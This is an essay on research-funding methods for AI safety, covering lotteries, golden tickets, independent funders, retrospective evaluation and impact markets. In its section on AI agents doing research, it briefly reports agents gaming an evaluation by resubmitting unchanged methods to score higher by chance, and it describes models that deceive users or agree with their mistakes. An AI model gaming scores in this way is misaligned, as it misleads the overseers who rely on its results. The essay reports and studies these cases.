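A funder who backs people lets them choose their own questions and change course when they find something surprising. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which funds people, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. According to MIT News, the HHMI group was 73 life scientists who received support between 1993 and 1995, and the economists tracked their work through 2006. The comparison groups were 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 scientists with an NIH award for highly promising projects. They counted how many papers were among the most cited in their fields and how often scientists began using new keywords, which they took as a sign of a change of subject.

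*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work, and attributes the result to the scheme's tolerance of failure over a long period. The NIH grants lasted three to five years, had more specific aims, and ended at once if the agency didn't renew them.

Tolerating early failure is nearly the opposite of staged funding, which stops paying for projects that start badly. In the ten-project example, suppose valuable projects usually start badly too, so that s is only 30 per cent while f stays at 10. A funder using the pilots then finds the valuable project about 22 per cent of the time, barely more often than by picking two at random. Funders should therefore be patient when good and bad work look alike for years, but can end funding early if the difference soon shows.

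However, HHMI did not choose its scientists at random. It may have noticed promise that prizes and publication records don't show, in which case some of the difference would have appeared without its funding. The comparison also can't separate the effect of choosing people from the effects of longer grants and looser aims.

Many applicants in AI safety are too new to have much of a record, so a funder who backs people instead of questions mostly replaces the ranking of questions with a ranking of people that is also unreliable. Letting researchers change course also has a drawback that matters less in biology. A researcher hired to study how AI systems acquire their goals may find that the most interesting next step is to make the systems more capable.

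### Lotteries above a threshold

If reviewers can reject weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder can choose among the rest by lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have done so.

The case for a lottery rests on how arbitrary funding decisions already are. Wang cites an Australian analysis of 2,705 applications, 620 of which were funded. It found that 59 per cent of the 620 would sometimes have been rejected by different reviewers, and that only 9 per cent of all the applications would have been funded every time. When an American stimulus law briefly gave one NIH institute more money, the institute funded 165 projects below its usual line along with 458 above it. The projects below the line were shorter and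 had smaller budgets, but their citation impact per million dollars was not clearly different.

From 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany compared a lottery with a jury's choices in a programme for risky ideas, as Knoke describes in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, an article for the foundation. In each round, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 anonymous proposals, and a jury removed the ineligible ones and chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then drew the same number by lot from all the eligible proposals, including the jury's choices. In both groups, 60 per cent of projects led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that patents and effects on careers were also very similar.

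These results are encouraging about fairness and average output, but they provide little evidence about breakthroughs. If each group had 70 projects, the true publication rates could still differ by about 16 percentage points in either direction. If a jury found one extra project worth as much as all the others together, the share of projects that led to a publication would barely change.

Women received one in six grants before the change and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applicants. Knoke attributes the rise to the draw favouring early-career researchers, a larger share of whom are women.

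The British Academy has awarded small grants by lottery since 2022. About 60 per cent of applicants pass its quality threshold and enter the draw. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent of applicants and from 11 to 17 per cent of award holders. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it was too early to judge the research. It had hoped to reduce its assessors' workload, but they now have almost twice as many applications to check against the threshold.

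The usual objection to lotteries is that a plainly weaker proposal can win while a stronger one loses. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* treats this as a defect of any lottery that gives every proposal above the threshold the same chance. Many funders therefore accept the very best proposals outright and draw lots only among those in the middle. Even then, small changes in scores can greatly change a proposal's chances. In an example from *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), two proposals each have a one-half chance of winning a single award. When a slightly higher score brings a third proposal into the draw, their chances fall to one-third each. The paper proposes selection probabilities that change gradually with the scores.

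A lottery also ignores what the reviewers know. Suppose they could rule out five of the ten projects without ever ruling out the valuable one. Drawing two of the remaining five at random would include the valuable project 40 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the reviewers' top two. That loss is small if the draw saves much of the reviewers' time, but it would be larger if their top two included the valuable project more often.

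A lottery may help an AI safety funder most by letting it check its ranking. If the funder scores every proposal and then awards a fifth of its money by lot, it will eventually learn how well some of the lower-scored projects did. With only a few dozen grants a year, that could take a decade.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

Averaging a panel's scores can rule out a proposal that one reviewer loves and the others dislike. Scores of 9, 3 and 3 average 5, so the proposal ranks below one with scores of 6, 6 and 5. Some funders let a reviewer overrule the panel with a "golden ticket". Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer in one programme guarantee funding for one proposal per round, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed its own trials.

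Such proposals are common enough for the rule to matter. In Swiss data that Wang cites, at least one reviewer voted above the funding boundary for 53 of 239 unfunded proposals.

To test whether the enthusiast tends to be right, Wang used 10,625 papers that a major machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang supposed that the conference could accept 10 per cent more papers each year, and compared ways of choosing the extra ones. One rule favoured papers whose highest score was far above the next highest, after adjusting for the panel's average and the number of reviewers. Another took the rejected papers with the highest average scores.

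Papers with the highest average reviewer scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers that only one reviewer was enthusiastic about. The papers with one enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers drawn at random, to within five points. On this evidence, a funder with money for a few more projects should fund those with the next-highest average scores.

The test is less decisive for an actual golden ticket, because a reviewer gives up nothing by giving a high score, while a reviewer with only one ticket may save it for a proposal they know unusually well. Wang could also verify later citations for only 69.8 per cent of the eligible papers, and an average percentile gives little extra credit to a paper that transforms its field. Some evidence on the other side comes from ARPA-E, an American energy research agency whose programme directors tend to fund proposals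 that divide reviewers. This has not significantly reduced short-term project performance, which suggests that a funder can tolerate some disagreement, though it doesn't show that the practice improves results.

### Several independent funders

Instead of giving each reviewer an override, donors can divide the money among funders who decide separately. Suppose one panel's first choice is the valuable project 30 per cent of the time, and its second choice is the valuable one 15 per cent of the time. With a budget of 20 it finds the project 45 per cent of the time. Two panels with the same skill and independent errors could each spend 10 on their first choice. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

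1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent

If both panels rely on the same advisers, they will tend to make the same first choice, and the advantage disappears. This is a real risk in a field as small as AI safety, where the people behind the main research lists overlap.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants to organisations working on the long-term survival of humanity, combines the judgments of several assessors, called recommenders, without requiring them to agree. *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* describes the method. The S stands for simulation. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. The donors state how much they want to rely on each recommender, and software calculates the grants that would result. Recommenders and donors can revise their figures after talking to one another.

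This resembles Peirce's rule of spending the next unit where it adds the most, except that several people make the estimates. One recommender who values an applicant's work highly enough can get it funded without majority support. The funding directory Granted AI quotes the fund as saying that the group of assessors changes regularly, which should keep one person's blind spots from becoming permanent. Applicants who can't wait for the next round can ask for a faster "speculation grant".

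The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, but there seems to be no published comparison between its choices and those an ordinary panel would have made from the same applications. Wang's result is a reason for caution, since the process gives weight to a single person's enthusiasm, which predicted little at the conference. However, the recommenders have to say how much they value each extra dollar, which is more demanding than giving a single score.

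A group of independent funders is also more likely than a single funder to pay for something harmful. If two funders each have a 10 per cent chance of overlooking the danger in a project, the chance that at least one funds it is 19 per cent, and each additional funder raises that chance. This matters little for most questions, because a bad grant only wastes money. For research that could help someone make a pathogen or speed up the development of dangerous systems, funders may want to veto one another's grants, even if they choose the rest separately.

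### Finding out early whether a project will fail

An individual researcher also has a budget, mostly of time, and can waste it by doing the steps of a project in the wrong order. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends starting with the step that gives the most information per unit of time about whether the project will fail. It observes that the natural order is from easiest to hardest, which wastes the work on the easy steps if the hard one then fails.

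If a step takes time t and succeeds with probability p, he measures its failure rate as

λ = −ln(p) / t

The researcher does the steps in order from highest rate to lowest. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy step takes half an hour and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Their rates are 0.21 and 0.23 per hour, so the hard step should come first.

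The formula assumes that the researcher can discover a failure at any moment during a step. If the researcher learns the result only at the end of the step, the easy step should come first. Starting there has a 10 per cent chance of saving four hours, or 24 minutes on average, while starting with the hard step has a 60 per cent chance of saving half an hour, or 18 minutes on average.

The differences can be much larger. Suppose the mathematical theory needs a central claim to hold in small trained networks, which takes two weeks to check and has a 50 per cent chance of success. It also needs a proof that takes 26 weeks and has an 80 per cent chance. The failure rate of the check is about 40 times that of the proof. A researcher who starts with the check will spend an average of 15 weeks before finishing or giving up, compared with nearly 28 if they start with the proof.

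Often no step is quick, so the researcher has to find a quick way to learn about a slow one. Before preparing a large dataset, for instance, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and look at them. Someone who plans to build a difficult component can first substitute the right answers for its output. If the whole system still performs badly, building the component wouldn't fix it.

Steinhardt warned against giving up too easily. One failed experiment might rule out only a thousandth of the ways to carry out an idea, so the researcher should ask why it failed and whether the other ways would fail for the same reason. His evidence that the approach works is mainly his own experience. After making little progress for more than a year, he finished a project every four months on average, though he had changed other habits too. The rule doesn't help a researcher choose which project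 to start, but it reduces the loss from a bad choice, which lets the researcher try more of the questions that a ranking would leave out.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems could make full projects as cheap as pilots are now. If each of the ten projects cost 2 instead of 10, the budget of 20 would pay for all of them, and nobody would need to rank them. Two experiments from 2026 suggest how close AI systems are to this for different kinds of question.

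Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults in language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. Each fault already had several public tests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier work, proposed training methods, tried each method on a small model for about 30 minutes, and shared the results. They continued until their results stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

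The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a test they had not seen and on larger models. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers with safety experience to spend up to eight hours each on their own ideas. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better than the best human method on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human method.

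The researchers submitted each idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing a result, while the agents could try about 150 methods for a fault and keep the best. Chen and colleagues therefore did not treat this as a direct comparison. The best of many noisy scores is also partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good, the top one would typically score more than 2.5 standard deviations above its true quality. The result on the unseen test is therefore more informative than the score the agents were trying to raise.

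An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents running for 48 hours would therefore cost $960, not counting the computers used for training, while one researcher would cost $1,200 for eight hours. At those rates, a funder wouldn't spend long ranking ideas for correcting one of these faults. Human guidance about where to start also didn't help, since 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

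But people had already chosen the ten faults and the tests for them. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that agents have nothing to aim at when a fault is new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Many of the agents' 1,601 methods were also similar. Of the methods for stopping models from agreeing with users' mistakes, 98 per cent trained the model on better answers that it had written itself. A funder who pays for many cheap attempts may get many versions of one idea, and would have to ask for variety. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel, results in realistic conversations improved for one fault and got worse for another.

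Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions that had no score to optimize. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas of language models and the other on detecting when data has changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its running costs, and additional money for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

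The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Repeating one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test newer models, so the result may not hold for long.

The agents' failures show a risk of staged funding. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it within ten hours when the result was weak. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five, and each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. In effect, they ran pilots with a very low s, which are worse than no pilots because they lead funders to drop the valuable project and make that decision seem justified.

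Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because a careful review takes an expert days. If agents improve, checking results will become the main cost. Suppose each of the ten projects costs 0.5 to run but 5 to check, and nobody can use a result until somebody has checked it. Running all ten costs 5, and the remaining 15 pays for three checks. If the funder picks those three at random, it finds the valuable result 30 per cent of the time. It would do better to pick them using the reviewers' original ranking, which put the valuable project in the top two 45 per cent of the time.

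AI systems may do some of the checking. The agents in the second experiment sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether it recognises good work or rejects everything. In the first experiment, a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues noted that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

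Mistakes may be harder to catch than cheating. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes many tasks that people can't easily judge, so even agents that aren't deceptive could produce convincing work with serious errors. Developers might then train a more powerful system, wrongly believing they had made it safe. For such questions, many unchecked answers could be worse than none, and a funder may do more good by paying for better ways to check answers.

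AI also makes proposals easier to write. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, announced in September 2026 that because of high application volumes and applicants' use of AI, its own staff would reject applications more quickly and applicants would do more of the reviewing. It also plans to have AI assess old applications and compare the results with the original decisions. This will show how often the AI agrees with past panels, but not which was right when they disagree.

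## Judging and paying for research after the results are in

Judging whether a panel or an AI system chose better requires looking at what the research led to. The conclusion can depend on how far back evaluators look and which results they start from. In the 1960s, two parts of the US government studied where useful inventions had come from and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

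The Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know what its weapons had gained from this. For *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including missiles, a howitzer and a cargo aircraft. They compared each with the equipment it replaced. When they found something new, they asked its makers where the idea had come from, then asked that source the same question, and so on back to whoever had thought of it. They counted each new idea, together with the first work to test it, as one event.

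The teams documented 710 events, classing 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Undirected science, which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem, accounted for 0.3 per cent of the events.

The early results caused controversy, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the undirected science in American universities, commissioned its own history, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). *TRACES* charted the research behind five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a way of trapping molecules in a frozen gas to study them. It found that all five originated in research with no practical mission.

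Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight generally traced technology back to about 1945 and accepted some science from as early as 1935, while TRACES went back further. Suppose four scientific discoveries led to a product 30 to 50 years later, and engineers added six improvements in the last 15 years. An assessor who looks back 20 years will credit science with none of the ten events, and one who looks back 50 years will credit it with 40 per cent. By Hindsight's own figures, basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon under development, and some undirected research took 20 years or more.

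The results also depended on which end products each study chose. Hindsight counted only what a new weapon had and its predecessor lacked, so it left out any science that both relied on. The project's director acknowledged that engineers constantly use Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which they learned as students, and that the project supported no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research. TRACES started from major innovations instead of upgrades. Two of its five, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientists, which helps explain why scientists contributed so much to them.

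Hindsight also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a better way to weld aluminium. The director defended this by arguing that a transistor would do little for a missile's computer if the other parts were still bulky and unreliable. That is a fair point about one missile, but the transistor also transformed thousands of other products, and a funder deciding what to support next would want to know that.

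Two teams separately studied the Mark 46 torpedo using the same rules and reached much the same results. One investigated almost 40 per cent more events than the other, and its list included about 90 per cent of the events on the other's. Both found similar patterns in who had paid for the research and who had done it. Because the teams used the same rules, their agreement doesn't show that they chose the right window or the right products.

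Each agency's study favoured the kind of research that the agency mainly paid for. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the NSF of using very unscientific studies to discredit the Defense Department's results in advance. Kostoff (1995) reviewed both projects along with peer review, citation counts and cost-benefit analysis, and concluded that no single method shows everything that research achieved.

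Neither project could show how often research of either kind succeeds, because both started from things that worked. Hindsight did not investigate any failures, including the Navaho missile, which never entered service but produced a great deal of useful technology. The project found that several important scientific ideas came from people whose colleagues doubted them and who had to leave the group and find new funding. At least four of these ideas grew into dominant technologies. The director concluded that every field needs several sources of funding. That may be right, but the evidence is limited because Hindsight did not count the people who broke away and achieved nothing.

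### How long to wait

A funder who judges the pathogen test and the mathematical theory after two years will probably prefer the test, since by then the company will have either used the result or ignored it. After twenty years, the test will concern a model that nobody runs any more, and the theory may have changed how companies train their systems. To avoid favouring one kind of work, the funder can decide before the research starts to judge it at several points, such as after two, five and fifteen years, and keep the scores from each point separate.

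Some groups already review past work at fixed intervals but don't pay for the work they judge to be good. LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, holds a review each winter of posts from the previous calendar year. Users nominate posts, review how well they have held up, and vote. Most posts are one to two years old by then, so the first excitement has faded, but it is still too soon to judge most theories. Because the voters are forum users, they may favor posts that shaped the forum's thinking over posts that changed what people did elsewhere.

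Several machine learning conferences wait longer, giving a test-of-time award to a paper from about ten years earlier that has had lasting influence. The award committee can choose only among papers that the conference accepted, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 preprint, could not win however influential it became. A funder also learns little from an award about the papers that didn't win. A vote on every nominated post is more useful for checking forecasts because it covers disappointments as well as successes.

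Researchers have begun to automate this kind of check. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) gave an AI system only the literature published before a certain date and had it propose research ideas on ten machine learning topics. Jiang then looked for papers from the following 30 months that matched the ideas, and scored each idea by the matching papers' citations and publication venues. These scores differed greatly from language models' ratings of the same ideas.

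This is an easy way to test whether a judge of ideas can predict what researchers will work on. But an idea that nobody pursued within 30 months will have no match, even if it is good, so the method is likely to undervalue neglected questions, which are the ones a funder could do most to help.

### Paying for results

In retroactive funding, a funder promises to pay for research that is later judged valuable, and names a date for judging it. Researchers who need the money sooner sell shares in the future payment to backers, and use the proceeds to do the work. On that date, the funder judges the results and pays for the good ones, and the backers receive their share. The shares are often called impact certificates, and a system in which people buy and sell them is an impact market.

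Suppose a project has a 20 per cent chance of earning a prize of 100. Its expected payment is

0.20 × 100 = 20

A backer who cares only about the average outcome will pay for the project if it costs less than 20. If it costs 15, the backer gains 5 on average but loses the whole 15 four times out of five. Somebody still has to forecast whether the research will succeed, but that is now the backer's job.

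The funder pays extra for this. If ordinary grants cost 15 each and 25 per cent of the funder's projects succeed, each success costs 60, compared with 100 for a prize. If only 10 per cent succeed, each success costs 150, and the prize is cheaper. In this example, the funder should promise prizes if its own choices would succeed less than 15 per cent of the time, so funders who distrust their rankings have the most to gain from prizes.

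Backers may forecast better than a panel because they can specialise, and because those who choose badly run out of money. But they have to predict what the judge will think as well as what the research will achieve. Suppose the judge recognises a valuable result 70 per cent of the time, and the funder keeps its promise 80 per cent of the time. The expected payment falls to

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 100 = 11.2

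Nobody will then pay 15 for the project unless the funder raises the prize to about 134. If backers know that the funder favors a certain kind of work, they will fund more of it, whether or not they think it is useful.

The judge also has to decide how much credit each project deserves. Project Hindsight's staff tried to develop a measure of each piece of research's value relative to its cost, but failed. More than 80 per cent of the events had been useful in more than one weapon, and a weapon's improvement usually came from combining many advances. Suppose the mathematical theory and a new test are worth 100 together, but nothing separately. Each team can truthfully say that the other's work would have been worthless without its own. If the funder therefore credits each team with the full 100, it pays 200 for work worth 100.

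### Manifund's experiments

Paul Christiano, who worked on learning from human feedback, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had both proposed versions of retroactive funding. Manifund, a nonprofit platform where donors can find projects to support, set out to put these proposals into practice, and it recounts the attempt in *What happened to impact markets?* After running a round of grants through his blog, Astral Codex Ten (ACX), Scott Alexander wanted to try a new way of funding projects. He and Manifund started with small projects on forecasting.

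After backers bought their shares, the staff had nothing to do for six months while the researchers worked. Judging was also only partly retrospective. In one ACX round, some projects were unfinished when the judges valued them, so the judges had to estimate what those projects might still achieve.

*Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* describes a later, larger attempt in which people could invest in more than 50 proposals, in fields from AI alignment and biotechnology to chicken law. Five funders, including the next year's ACX Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), would award prizes to successful projects a year later. Together these funders gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, only part of which could go to prizes. Investors could use their winnings only for charitable donations.

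In 2026 Manifund reported that its small tests "didn't pan out". It thought an impact market at that scale was more trouble than it was worth, because it took a lot of coordination and few people had an investor's skill at judging young projects. Manifund's founder had offered to lead a session on the subject at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. A sympathetic reader who works for a health charity commented on *What happened to impact markets* that they still didn't understand how such a market would work for them.

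These results show that small impact markets are hard to run, but they don't show whether such markets pick better research than a panel would. To find out, someone would have to let backers and a panel choose from the same proposals, fund both selections and have the same judges assess the results. Manifund still hopes language models will make it cheaper to put a price on projects. It also suggests that founders of new AI safety groups could set up companies. Early backers would buy ordinary shares, and a large funder could later pay the company a prize or buy shares at a higher price. Investors and lawyers already know how to handle such deals. However, many AI safety groups are nonprofits, which have no shares to sell.

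Manifund has put most of its effort into regranting, in which experts each receive a budget to give away as they choose. When it announced its 2025 programme, it had raised $2.25 million and planned to give each expert at least $100,000, according to *Manifund 2025 regrants*. A funder can make regranting partly retroactive by giving bigger budgets to people whose earlier grants turned out well. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson looked back at earlier grants, including some that were poor fits. Publishing the disappointing cases is useful because a list of successes doesn't show how many other grants were made.

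*When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) tries to quantify Manifund's best-known success. Timaeus, a group that studies how a model's inner workings develop during training, raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's experts. In June 2026 it merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. If Timaeus deserves 20 per cent of the credit for that grant, its share is $32 million, about 53 times what it raised in 2023. If the early donors had owned shares, Manifund's $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its experts had given away in total.

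Manifund presents this as a thought experiment, and the result depends heavily on the 20 per cent of credit given to Timaeus. If Timaeus deserves 5 per cent, the return is 13 times instead of 53. The figure also comes from a single grant, chosen because it had done so well. More importantly, the calculation measures success by how much money arrived later. Coefficient Giving made its grant because it expected Resolution to do valuable work. If that expectation proves wrong, the early donors will have correctly predicted a large funder's decision without making AI safer.

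Readers of the same article discussed a simpler scheme. If a small funder gives a group $50,000 and a large funder later gives it $500,000, the group would use $50,000 of the larger grant to repay the small funder. Small funders often hold back from projects they expect a larger funder to support, and this scheme would give them a reason to support those projects early. SFF's speculation grants already work similarly. The scheme would be useful if small funders are faster, since a group could start months sooner. It wouldn't help anyone find projects that the large funder doesn't like, because nobody would repay those grants.

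### Harm, delay and judges who don't pay

A backer can lose no more than the cost of the project, even if the project does enormous harm. Suppose research on a dangerous pathogen costs 15 and has an equal chance of bringing a benefit of 100 or a harm of 200. On average, its harm exceeds its benefit by 50. But a backer who is paid 100 for the good result and nothing for the bad one gains 35 on average, after subtracting the cost.

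To avoid rewarding lucky gambles, the funder could pay only what a well-informed person would have expected a project to be worth before it began. The project in this example would then earn nothing. But the judge would have to make that estimate after learning the outcome, and hindsight bias would distort it. An independent risk assessment written before the work starts would help. The funder could also ask backers for a deposit, which they would forfeit if the project did harm. Any deposit above 70 would make the example project a bad investment. No backer could afford a large enough deposit for research that could cause a catastrophe, so the funder would do better to exclude such research from the start.

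Researchers need money long before anyone can judge their results. Backers are supposed to provide it, but Manifund found too few people with the skill to do so, and a newcomer unknown to backers may find it as hard to attract one as to win a grant. A funder can pay part of the cost in advance. For the project that costs 15 and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the prize has to be more than 75 to attract a backer. If the funder gives a grant of 10 at the start, the backer covers only 5, and the prize needs to be just over 25. The funder's expected cost is the same, but the funder takes back most of the risk and has to choose who gets the grants.

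A promise to pay in five years depends on the funder surviving that long and keeping its word. Manifund grew out of a charity project that received $500,000 in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed about seven months later along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. One reader of Manifund's account thought that people would have little incentive to do the work if they weren't sure anyone would pay for it. To make payment more certain, the funder can put the prize money in a separate account at the start, publish the criteria and name the judges. It can also use several judges from different organisations, so that a backer doesn't depend on one person's taste. An unexpected discovery like emergent misalignment might not fit any of the published criteria, so the funder could set aside a small part of the prize money for such results.

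The same reader objected that much of the work would have happened anyway. Paying for a finished project can't change it, so the payment does good only if other people see it and try something they otherwise wouldn't have. A single surprise award leads to very little new work of this kind, but paying on the same terms every year may lead to a lot.

Retroactive funding is hardest to apply to work on catastrophic risk. Suppose a project lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent. There is a 90 per cent chance that no catastrophe would have happened even without the project, and a 9 per cent chance that one happens despite it. The project has only a 1 per cent chance of making the difference, and even then people observe only that no catastrophe happened. If a catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to pay for the work.

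A funder can pay for earlier signs of success instead, such as a company delaying a release because of a test, or an independent team confirming that a safety method works on newer models. A judge can check these results within a year or two, but they show decision value more clearly than risk reduction. Backers will also support whatever produces the signs. If the prize is for delayed releases, they will prefer tests that raise many alarms, including false ones.

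### Using old results in the next ranking

Even a funder that pays for everything in advance can use retrospective scores to improve its next ranking of proposals. It needs to save each proposal's original score, the reason for that score, and a checkable forecast, such as "a company will change its release process because of this test within two years". Later assessors should judge the results without seeing the original scores, or they may favor the projects that the panel liked. They should also assess some low-scored projects, which the funder will have if it awards part of its money by lottery.

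With few grants, the funder shouldn't let the record change its mind too much. Suppose it expected 20 per cent of projects in some field to succeed, and trusts that estimate about as much as it would trust the results of ten projects. It then funds 20 projects and 6 of them succeed, which is 30 per cent. Combining the two gives

(2 + 6) / (10 + 20) ≈ 27 per cent

Next time, the funder should give projects in that field a 27 per cent chance rather than 20 or 30. It can keep the same kind of record for each reviewer and give more weight to those whose forecasts have been accurate.

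The record can mislead if some fields take longer to produce results. A funder who counts every unfinished theory as a failure will move money towards tests, and will then have fewer theories to judge next time. Counting unfinished theories as undecided is better. Suppose one of ten theoretical projects has succeeded after three years, and in similar fields about a quarter of successes come that early. The funder should then expect about four of the ten to succeed eventually. That estimate rests on one success and a guess about which fields are similar, so it is a reason to keep funding some theory and to look again in a few years.
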